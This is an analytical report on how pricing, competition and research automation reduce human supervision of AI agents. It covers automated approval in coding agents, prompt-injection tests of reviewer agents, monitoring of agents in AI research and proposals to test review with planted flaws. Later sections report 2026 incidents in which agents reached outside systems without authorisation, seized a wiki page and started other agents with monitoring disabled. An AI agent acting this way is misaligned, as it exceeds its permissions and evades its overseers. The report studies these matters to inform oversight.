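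Suppose a vendor charges 99 cents per resolution and spends 20 cents on computing per attempt, while the shop pays a clerk $10 a case and loses $60 when a wrong answer passes as a resolution. If half of wrong answers pass, the shop wants the agent to answer only when it is at least 74% likely to be right. The vendor makes about 30 cents per attempt on average even if the agent is certain to be wrong, because it still collects the fee half the time. If only a tenth of wrong answers pass, the shop's threshold falls to 36% and the vendor's rises to 11%. The vendor's threshold is higher than the shop's only if fewer than about 4% of wrong answers pass.

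When vendors charge for results, the quality of the check on those results matters more than the principle of paying for them. Vendors run the checks themselves. For example, Zendesk's model judges whether Zendesk's agent succeeded. The Pricing Conundrum, a newsletter about pricing, argues that neither silence nor an automated reading of the conversation shows whether a customer was satisfied or gave up and went to a competitor.

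In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a client reported checking 100 tickets and finding that about 30% had not been resolved automatically. The client said its staff might take more than 72 hours to reply in busy seasons, and by then the system could have counted the silence as a resolution. Another client complained on Zendesk's help site that a message saying the office was closed counted as a resolution. These are individual complaints from before the 2026 changes, and nobody has published a comparable audit of the new rules, but they show the kind of error to expect when the waiting period starts with an automatic reply.

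Clients have some protection. They can write their own rules for when Fin must hand over a case, and since May, Zendesk (2026) has listed the individual tickets that a client has paid for. Each month, a manager could phone 50 of the customers who filed those tickets, which would give her a better estimate of *u* than the vendor's check. Clients can also refuse to renew, so a vendor that wants to keep them has a reason to be stricter than its contract requires. The published terms don't prove that any vendor has made people harder to reach.

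Refunding the fee still leaves most of the damage with the shop. If an agent wrongly pays out $60 and the customer never returns to the conversation, the vendor keeps its 99-cent fee. Even if the vendor refunded that fee, the shop would be down $60 unless the contract or a court made the vendor pay. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, has offered more than a refund of one fee. According to Exame, it promised up to $10 million in credits if Devin's engineering work was worth less than the client had paid. The credits can only be spent on Cognition's services, so they cost the company less than cash.

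### Selling labour instead of software

Vendors also charge by result because companies spend far more on wages than on software. If each of the 1,000 support staff costs $5,000 a month, the wage bill is $5 million, and the $100,000 for seats is 2% of that. A vendor that offers to do the work of 800 staff can ask for a tenth of their $4 million in wages instead of competing for the software budget.

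In TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*, Zendesk's president of product, Shashi Upadhyay, tells buyers to think of agents as "a unit of labor". Zendesk had already introduced a plan in November 2024 that let clients move spending between human staff and AI agents, and its May 2026 announcement called the agents "team members". Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Are Outcome-Based and Hybrid AI Pricing Models Rewriting the Vendor Playbook?*, notes that Automation Anywhere, another software company, increasingly ties its prices to measures including the hours of labour its products replace.

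An agent looks cheap compared with wages, but the vendor can't charge a fixed fraction of a wage for long because clients will compare its price with other vendors'. HubSpot's $0.50 is already about half of Fin's $0.99. The number of cases can also grow. Eggemeier told Tutova that he had contacted companies' customer service about ten times in a week, more than in the whole previous year, because the answers now came instantly. A company that pays by outcome is billed for each extra question, while one that pays for seats can handle some of them at no extra charge.

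Outcome-based pricing has spread beyond customer service. *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises an August report in The Information, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI had begun letting some large customers pay only when its AI does the job. Salesforce lets companies negotiate contracts based on how much its agents raise revenue or cut costs. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, wants to be able to charge a client $2 for helping it earn $20 or $40.

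### Why most vendors still mix prices

Benioff's version appeals to clients because it measures something they care about, but the agent's contribution is hard to prove. If a shop's sales rise by 10% after it adopts an agent, the cause could be a better product, an advertising campaign or Christmas shopping. The payments company Stripe warns that customers may dispute who deserves the credit unless the contract has explicit rules for attribution. Closed conversations are much easier to count than extra revenue, but they are weaker evidence that the client benefited.

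Vendors define outcomes differently, which makes it hard for buyers to compare offers. TechTarget's *Customer service AI pricing just turned into the biggest shell game* points out that vendors still control what counts as an outcome. Under a flat price per outcome, a password reset also costs as much as an hour-long billing dispute, so the vendor benefits most when the agent settles many easy cases.

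In a survey by the research firm Futurum in the first half of 2026, 43% of buyers preferred to pay by how much they use the software (consumption pricing), 27% preferred to pay by outcome, and fewer than one in five still wanted to pay by user. Under consumption pricing, a vendor earns more when its agent takes more steps, whether or not those steps help.

Most large vendors therefore combine the methods. Zendesk includes 5 to 15 automated resolutions a month with each seat on its older plans, so a client that cuts staff also loses part of its free allowance. Salesforce has simultaneously sold its agents at $2 a conversation, about 10 cents an action and $125 a month per user. Clients must also upgrade their plans to let other companies' agents use data held in Salesforce's software, so Salesforce can profit from agents even if nobody uses its own interface.

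The Pricing Conundrum predicts that outcome-based charges will shrink to one part of the bill as agents take on broader work whose results are harder to define. That would weaken the vendor's incentive to keep people out of the work, since it would lose only part of its income when a case goes to a clerk. A shop that wants its clerk to approve every refund can already avoid that incentive by paying Salesforce per user, because Salesforce earns the same $125 however many refunds the clerk stops.

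## How does rivalry between developers change their agent products?

Pricing gives a vendor one reason to let its agent handle refunds without a clerk, and competition may give it another. AI model developers compete for the same users, and since 2023 they have released agents that do more and more without asking permission, often within weeks of one another.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

The first widely popular agent came from outside the large companies. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program in which OpenAI's GPT-4 split a goal into steps and carried them out by searching the web and writing files. It stopped for approval before each command unless the user turned on a "continuous" mode. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, which usually limited it more than the approvals did.

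In March 2024 Cognition announced Devin, a programming agent that works on its own computer, with a command line, a code editor and a browser. A user can give it a job and look at the result later. Nobody approves the steps in between, but because Devin works on a separate machine, most of its mistakes do no damage until somebody accepts the finished code.

Developers next released agents that operate ordinary software. In October 2024 Anthropic released a "computer use" feature that let Claude move the mouse, click buttons and fill in forms with the user's consent. NZ Herald's *Anthropic says latest AI model can control users' computers* noted similar moves by OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI released a browser agent, Operator, in January 2025, and that July *Introducing ChatGPT agent* announced an agent that could use a whole computer. OpenAI trained this agent to check with the user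 before any destructive or irreversible action, according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*.

Rivals matched each other's coding agents about as quickly. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent in April. By July 2026, according to Osmani's list of their features, both could work towards a goal until they met a measurable condition, split a job among subagents and start work automatically. Elon Musk's AI company was much slower. It released its first coding agent in May 2026, and SpaceX, which now owns the company, agreed in June to buy the coding start-up Cursor for $60 billion, according to NDTV's *SpaceXAI Unveils Grok Bot To Work Like A Team Of AI Agents*.

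Developers also began to advertise how long their agents could work alone. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its product chief, Mike Krieger, said that one customer had left it coding for 30 hours, up from seven hours with an earlier model for a different client (iTnews, *Anthropic launches Claude 4.5, touts better abilities, targets business customers*). These anecdotes indicate what Anthropic thought would sell, though they aren't a measurement of how much its agents had improved. To work for 30 hours unattended, an agent can't stop every few minutes to wait for a user.

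OpenClaw, the agent that set off the current wave, is again free software that people run on their own computers. It came out in November 2025, and The Indian Express' *Elon Musk's answer to Claude Cowork* calls it the breakout moment for agents that handle everyday work. Users let it manage their inboxes, book restaurants and check them in for flights. In February 2026 OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, to lead its next generation of personal agents, as Exame's *Por que OpenAI, Apple e Meta estão de olho nos agentes pessoais* (2026) reports.

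### Four personal agents in ten weeks

Between 11 August and 21 October 2026, four companies launched always-on agents that act for one person or a small business.

| Agent | Launch | Where it stops for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot (SpaceX) | 11 August | Payments, two-factor login checks and other approvals |
| Muse (Meta) | 8 September | Purchases and other sensitive steps; for small businesses, anything it publishes, sends or spends |
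| dots (OpenAI) | 29 September | Wherever the user's rules require it, for example before it changes a password, permanently deletes data or installs software |
| Duet (Anthropic) | 21 October | Sending a message, paying, signing a document or deleting a file |

NDTV Profit's *SpaceX AI, Cursor Launch Grok Bot In Beta As 'AI Teammate'* (2026) describes the limits on Grok Bot, Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse* (2026) describes those on Muse, and *Meta Muse și ChatGPT Dots par aproape identice* (2026), from the Romanian site Playtech, describes those on dots. Duet also may not trade securities or move money between accounts, even with the user's approval, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*.

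Google and Microsoft were already selling their own agents. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes Google's Gemini Spark as an agent that keeps working across Google's services after the user switches off their phone. Microsoft added an "Agent Mode" to Word and Excel in September 2025, using Anthropic's models.

The four new agents are very similar. Each has a computer in the cloud, keeps working after the user closes the app, and connects to other companies' software. OpenAI advertises more than 4,000 connections and Anthropic more than 6,000. On the day dots appeared, Meta added a version of Muse for small businesses. The companies differ more on price. Muse has a free tier. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* reports that a $20 monthly plan will include Duet, while dots require a $100 plan.

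Gaps of three or four weeks between launches are too short for one company to have built its agent in response to another's. OpenAI had hired Steinberger seven months before dots appeared, so the companies were probably developing these products in parallel, as the models became good enough and OpenClaw showed that people wanted them. Rivalry is easier to see in when and how they launched. Anthropic released Duet as a preview with a waiting list while admitting that the agent could misjudge urgency and was weak at errands such as booking tickets. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI launched dots less than a day after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. But dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, not the delayed model.

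### How automated approval became Claude Code's default

The clearest record of a developer loosening supervision is Anthropic's series of changes to permission prompts in Claude Code. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated approval, in which a software check decides whether to approve actions instead of the user. It was an optional preview for Team customers, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. All users could choose it from 10 July, and on 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow within a week.

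The company also stopped charging those customers for the extra computing the check uses. Users who had already picked their own default might see a one-time question about switching. Everyone else got a notice, after which their new sessions ran without prompts for each action.

OpenAI introduced something similar a month after Anthropic's preview. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of Codex in which a second agent approves or refuses actions in the user's place. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex never needs permission for 9,280 of them, such as editing files in an agreed folder. Without the second agent, the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The second agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused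 cases, and the other three reached a person.

In June, *The End of Code Review* (Vaughan, 2026) still described Codex as sending approval requests to the user by default, so Anthropic seems to have gone further by changing Claude Code's default. But Codex's ordinary mode already interrupted people less. In OpenAI's example, only about 7% of actions needed approval, whereas Claude Code's old default asked about every command and file change. OpenAI's users therefore had less to gain from a new default.

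Anthropic gave large business customers more time to review the change. In August, it kept automated approval optional for its Enterprise plan and for companies that use Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider. It planned to make automated approval their default about a month later, but in late October it was still telling Enterprise administrators to expect an email before the change. These administrators can also lock one setting for the whole organisation or turn automated approval off.

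Businesses have a reason to want this choice, because the employee who clicks "approve" is seldom the person held responsible for any damage. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated the approval prompts, but skipping them was too dangerous to allow from a security and legal standpoint. Other firms used their control to adopt the new mode faster. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made it the default for all 550 of its employees.

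### Rivalry, demand or safety

Users were removing permission prompts before Anthropic did. The company found that 5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule allowing any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built his own substitute for the prompts before Anthropic released one. His program sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed sensitive ones to a person. Vorwerck's account is marketing for Anthropic, but a customer building a product because he can't buy it is good evidence of demand.

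The same customers still want some approval prompts. Zhou goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code, because he wants to read each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who runs platform engineering at Garner Health, set the software not to approve emails or messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every step by hand when he works on live systems. Duet and Muse stop at similar points, before messages and payments. Developers competing only to interrupt people least would have cut these prompts too, so customer demand seems to explain which ones remain.

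Safety alone can't explain the new default. If Anthropic had wanted only to protect people from tired reviewers, it could have kept the prompts and run its automated check after them, requiring both approvals for each command. That would have stopped slightly more dangerous commands in its study of testers but kept every interruption. Anthropic's announcement mentions longer autonomous work before it mentions catching dangerous commands, and Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

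Still, safety probably affected the timing. Anthropic launched the mode with a warning, tested it for several months and made it the default only when the results were favourable. The change was an improvement for users who had switched off the prompts, but not for those who read each one carefully. OpenAI also presents its version as safer than having no checks, because frustrated users were switching to a mode in which nothing outside the model blocks a harmful action.

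The evidence for rivalry as a separate cause is weaker. OpenAI's reviewer appeared too soon after Anthropic's to be a copy, and there is no sign that Anthropic was matching a rival when it changed the default. Rivalry may instead have made developers' demands harder to ignore, because a developer who tires of Claude Code's prompts can switch to Codex in an afternoon.

The most useful evidence is that Anthropic treated individuals and businesses differently. It had the same software and test results for both groups and competes hard for both, yet it moved individuals first and gave companies time to object. The difference is that companies have administrators who review security changes before accepting them. Competition therefore seems to push a vendor towards whatever its buyers care about, which for a programmer working alone is mostly speed.

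Two observations would better distinguish between the explanations. One is the share of users who return to the old prompts after trying the new default, since people tend to keep a default even if they didn't want it. The other is how competitors respond when one company drops a limit that they still have. If one company let its personal agent make payments without approval and competitors followed within weeks, with no new evidence that this was safe, rivalry would be the best explanation.

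### Competing on safety

Developers also try to win customers by being safer than their rivals. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with automated approval turned on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer, and 19.03% with Codex's checks turned off.

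The comparison comes from Anthropic, one of the two competitors, and it left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer the week before Anthropic published the results. Ten attempts at the same scenario may well end the same way, so the test is closer to 72 independent trials than to 720. Zero successes in 72 trials are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The test also provides little evidence about automated approval, because attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with every check switched off. Nearly all of Anthropic's advantage therefore came from its models.

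Competition can still improve the products. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. OpenAI reported that its own reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases where the agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection, but warned that testers had sometimes tricked the reviewer into approving commands. Each company measures its software on its own examples, so a buyer can't tell from these figures which check is better.

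Developers sell business customers control over agents as a feature, and a vendor that didn't offer it would lose sales to one that did. OpenAI's workspace agents, launched in April 2026 for teams, work within permissions the customer sets. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that administrators decide who may create agents and which tools they may use. In July OpenAI (2026) launched Presence, a product for running agents in customer service and internal work, and promised companies that they could improve their agents "without giving up control".

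Individuals have much less information for judging an agent. When Meta launched Muse, it stressed safety and privacy, citing a monitoring system called Sentinel and promising to keep what the agent learns away from its advertising business. Meta's former security chief called the agent an "insane" privacy risk. Few buyers can judge who is right, and they can't watch an agent that works while they sleep.

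Safety also sells best when it protects the buyer. To illustrate its automated check, Anthropic describes three actions that the check stopped inside the company: publishing an internal report, destroying training jobs, and giving Claude far too much access to an account. All three would have hurt Anthropic itself. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against harm that their agents do to strangers, so competition rewards that kind of safety less. Some formal models of a safety race start from this idea.

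### If a few agents win

Competitive pressure depends on users being able to switch developers, and Max von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that they may soon be unable to. Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In his account, AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so developers need another way to keep their customers, and agents provide one. An agent that knows a person's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email is much harder to replace than a chatbot.

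The largest companies also start with an advantage, since Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office. Von Thun accuses these companies of restricting rivals' access to their platforms and buying up potential challengers. He expects today's fierce competition to give way to a monopoly or oligopoly. A company whose agent stood between buyers and sellers could then charge unreasonable commissions or steer users towards whatever paid the company most.

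Some of the evidence supports him. Duet carries over the memory and connected apps from a user's existing Claude account, so Claude customers can start easily and have something to lose by leaving. SpaceX bought Cursor, and OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator. Access is already a source of conflict, since a large online retailer blocked Muse from its shopping site soon after launch. The retailer cited privacy and security, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*, but it might also not want another company's software choosing what its customers buy.

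Von Thun concedes that the market is still competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to appear. Four companies entered it within ten weeks. OpenClaw remains open-source software under a foundation that OpenAI supports, so people can still run an agent that none of the giants owns. He also does not show how hard it is to switch agents in practice. Most of the lock-in would disappear if users could export what an agent has learned about them and every agent connected to the same thousands of apps. He wants regulators to require that kind of compatibility.

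The prospect of lock-in may make today's rivalry more intense. If customers will be hard to win later, a company has good reason to launch early, charge little and have its agent ask for few approvals while people are still choosing. Meta's free tier fits that strategy, though Meta has always offered its products this way. A company that had already won would feel less pressure from rivals to remove approval prompts, but it would also lose fewer customers if its agent made mistakes.

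Purchase approvals would protect users less in such a market. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle asks an agent to buy a new one with her refund, and the agent's owner earns a commission from one shop. The agent shows her a $60 kettle from that shop and asks her to approve the payment. She can refuse, but she won't know that another shop sells the same kettle for $45 unless she looks elsewhere.

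## Is competition removing people from AI research itself?

AI developers also use agents to build their next models. A shop that stops checking refunds saves about a dollar a case, and one saving doesn't make the next any larger, but a developer that finishes a better model sooner can use it to build the one after that. In a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". If so, a developer loses more by waiting for people than a shop does.

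The loss also grows with each model. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to build, and people spend three of those months on steps that software can't speed up. Suppose also that each model cuts the other nine months by a tenth. After *n* rounds, the months needed are

$$T_n = 3 + 9 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

At first, the human steps take up a quarter of the time. After ten rounds, the whole job takes about six months, and the human steps take up half of it. A developer that resisted removing people in the first round would find it much harder to resist in the tenth.

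The numbers are illustrative, and they assume that every model speeds up research as much as the last one did. If good ideas get harder to find, the gains shrink, and there is less reason to hurry. OpenAI names computing power as another limit, which may matter more as the others ease. A lead also lasts only until rivals can copy whatever produced it.

### How much of the work agents do

Pistillo and his co-authors at Apollo Research call the transfer of AI research to agents "Handoff". They divide it into the work itself, the review of that work, and decisions about what to research and what to approve. They define it as complete when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the research.

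The hands-on work of AI research, such as writing code, has been automated the most. Anthropic says that by November 2026 Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. That count would include code that engineers requested, reviewed and sent back for changes before accepting, so it is compatible with close supervision. It is also weak evidence of productivity. According to The Decoder, Anthropic concedes that an eightfold rise in the code its developers produce "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, and that Claude's code was somewhat worse than people's in late 2025.

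A better measure is a scale of automation from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and assemble the pieces. At level 4 ("AI leads"), agents do most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, redirect the work and approve the result. Anthropic estimates that over 90% of its AI research and development is at level 3 or above, and it found no part of the work it measured at level 5. The share that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That is a fast shift from close to looser supervision, but people still approve the results.

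In mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 agent workdays of eight hours each for every human workday in its research organisation. By the autumn the figure was 5.7. Pistillo and colleagues give both figures per human workday, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) gives the second per researcher per calendar day. If Infobae is right, the autumn figure is closer to eight agent workdays per human workday, assuming a five-day week. The agent hours include failed attempts.

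More than a tenth of the researchers ran at least 16 agents at once by mid-October, according to the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Someone who divided an eight-hour day equally among 16 agents could give each one half an hour. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many of them already value agents above some of their colleagues.

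### Who reads what the agents did

Software does most of the safety review. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' sessions a week. Other software filters and summarises these, and people read about 50. Because the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read between one in a million and one in two million. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' sessions is sent for review.

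These tiny shares don't prove that review is poor. Most flags may be false alarms, and the automated check in Claude Code caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The quality of review depends on whether the software passes on the right 50 transcripts. Anthropic has said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the 50 are the worst cases of the week or just the ones the software found easiest to recognise.

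Engineers also review code before it goes into use, separately from safety review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this code review had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's work, as Amdahl's law predicts. So people there were still reading code, but the company had a strong reason to want them to read less of it.

### What people still decide

Decisions have shifted from people to AI less than other parts of research. At both companies, people set the direction of research, and senior staff decide whether to take the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model. The body of Apollo's report also says that consequential decisions remain under human control, but its summary goes further, inferring from Claude's 26% that companies are increasingly handing over "safety assessments and deployment decisions". By Anthropic's definition, however,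 a person approves the output of the work that Claude leads.

The report also says AI companies expect a complete handoff between 2027 and 2028. One of its two sources for this is OpenAI, whose target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision, which would fall far short of a company with no people involved.

There are early signs that people's role in AI research is shrinking. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. But those who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One of them told the company he had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

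### Evidence that agents still need people

Agents' results are weaker than their running hours suggest. OpenAI's September study covered six months of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A person had stepped in at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully. The share that agents complete unaided has risen since March, but OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If researchers learned to hand over only what agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

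Agents also seem weaker at the parts of research that are harder to score. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers told the company that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that someone has to check closely before scaling it up. According to iXBT, staff also thought they were better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. These are people's opinions of their own skills, so they are weaker evidence than a blind comparison would be.

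The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. On that estimate, Anthropic's models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

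METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Fully autonomous contributions were few, though METR saw signs that they would soon play a larger part. Anthropic therefore seems to have doubled its pace with people still involved, which is evidence against the idea that a developer must remove them to keep up, at least so far. That could change, because an assistant stops speeding up the work once people are the slowest part of the process, and METR, though not confident, saw no major bottleneck elsewhere that would stop further progress over the coming year.

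The estimate could be too high. Anthropic's index of benchmarks covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster. METR gave almost no weight to employees' belief that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report.

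### What rivalry has to do with it

A developer would use agents in research even if it had no rivals, because they save time and money. The evidence that competition adds to this incentive is mostly indirect. The Next Web reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who leads. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* contrasts that call with METR's finding that the company's pace had doubled. Most of the acceleration came before his call, so the two conflict less than it may seem. Both are consistent with a company that would prefer a slower race but won't drop out of it alone.

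Rivalry has a clearer effect on what outsiders can see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious reason, but it also implies that rivals could copy at least some of what Anthropic has learned, which would make its lead less durable than one that compounds by itself.

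Secrecy matters most when a company has to judge its own safety limits. In its November filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence is ambiguous, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Still, a company that is racing others and preparing to sell shares has good reasons to favor a later date for crossing the threshold.

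### Did weaker supervision cause the incidents of 2026?

During 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing or training reached outside computer systems without authorisation, including systems belonging to companies and in some cases governments. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents also took over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI failed to disclose it. Pistillo and colleagues call these the first real cases of "bounded" loss of control, meaning potentially serious harm that people can still contain.

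Removing human approvers was probably not the main cause, because training and testing involve far too many actions for people to approve each one, and most of these cases probably never had an approver. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

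Gaps in monitoring and containment are a more likely cause. After the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened the environments its agents run in and extended its monitoring to more of them, while it paused some training. It would have had little reason to tighten containment or extend monitoring if the earlier arrangements had been adequate. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's agents started other agents with monitoring switched off, so software supervision can fail in a way that a human supervisor would not.

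Incidents may also have become more frequent because agents were used more. OpenAI's researchers ran their agents for about 11 times as many hours in October as in May. If the chance of an incident per hour had stayed the same, incidents would have become 11 times as frequent with no change in supervision. Distinguishing the effect of greater use from that of weaker supervision would require comparing incidents per agent hour with the share of activity that was monitored, and no developer has published such a comparison. Competition could have contributed to both, by encouraging companies to run more agents or to run them before the safeguards were ready. However, the time that OpenAI's researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the July attack.

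### What Apollo wants developers to report

Pistillo and colleagues propose a common standard for reporting how far handoff has gone. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, would draft it, and independent assessors would check companies' reports.

To test review, they suggest planting flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, and counting how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. American airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to baggage screeners' X-ray displays. Companies would also report how long they take to notice, review and fix a problem. Reviewers reading 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years to get through an incident that produced 5,000 flags, although a company would presumably read faster in an emergency.

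Each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, such as approving a large training run, and disclose any that an agent made anyway. It would plant bad proposals to see whether the people in charge reject them. It would also report automation levels for each kind of task and flag any line of research in which agents lead every step, which an average can't reveal. The average would be 25% whether agents led all the work in a quarter of a company's projects and none in the rest, or a quarter of the work in every project.

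Planted flaws are the most useful part of the proposal because they test whether human review works, not just whether it happens. The results would probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform, since people who suspect a test pay more attention. The proposal also lets companies report to the government in confidence, which would address much of McCandlish's objection about helping rivals. The public would then have to trust the government's interpretation of the figures, much as it now has to trust METR's.

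## Does one party's use of agents force others to follow?

The few companies that build leading AI models watch one another closely, and each has a fair idea of what it would lose by slowing down. Most firms are not in a race like that. An online shop may not know whether its rivals let agents issue refunds, and its customers may not care. In an adoption cascade, each party that adopts agents puts those that haven't at a greater disadvantage, so adoption by a few can lead to adoption by many.

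### A threshold model

Suppose 100 online shops sell similar goods, and each can buy an agent that pays refunds without a clerk's approval. The agent saves a shop $100 a month whatever the others do. As instant refunds become common, customers also start to avoid slow shops and buy from a large marketplace instead. Each rival with an agent therefore costs a shop without one $10 a month in sales. Let *n* be the number of rivals with agents and $c_i$ the monthly cost of the agent to shop *i*, including the mistakes a clerk would have caught. The shop adopts when

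$$100 + 10n > c_i$$

The cost varies because a wrong refund hurts a jeweller more than a seller of phone cases.

| Number of shops | Monthly cost of the agent | Rivals with agents before adopting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $80 | 0 |
| 20 | $280 | 19 |
| 40 | $380 | 29 |
| 20 | $700 | 61 |
| 10 | $1,200 | never |

Ten shops adopt immediately. The others would then gain $200 by adopting, which is less than the agent would cost any of them, so adoption stalls at ten. Suppose a vendor then gives free trials to some of the $280 shops. Eight trials bring the number of agents to 18 and the gain to exactly $280, so nobody else joins, and adoption falls back to ten when the trials end. Nine trials bring the number to 19 and the gain to $290. The other eleven $280 shops then adopt, which raises the gain to $400, so the $380 shops follow, then the $700 shops, and adoption stops at 90.

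The cascade leaves most of these shops worse off. A shop whose agent costs $380 a month now saves $100 and has the same customers as before. It can't afford to be the only one to drop its agent, because it would lose $890 a month in sales.

The threshold exists only because the gain from adopting grows as others adopt. If the customers who left slow shops went to the early adopters instead of the marketplace, a shop would gain $1,090 by adopting at any stage, partly from customers it took and partly from customers it kept. Ninety shops would adopt immediately, without a push.

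### Rivals, counterparties and attackers

Rivals that use agents put pressure on a firm by taking its sales, which depends on customers noticing the difference and being able to leave. Counterparties, the people and firms it deals with, put pressure on it during the deal itself. A shop that reads claims by hand is slower than the customers' agents that write them, and a person haggling with a well-informed agent may settle for a worse price. The firm can sometimes refuse to deal with agents, though.

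The model's threshold doesn't apply to attackers, because nobody can refuse to deal with them and a single attacker with agents is enough to create the pressure. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The software did 80 to 90% of the work, and people made only a few decisions in each campaign. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they compromised to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds.

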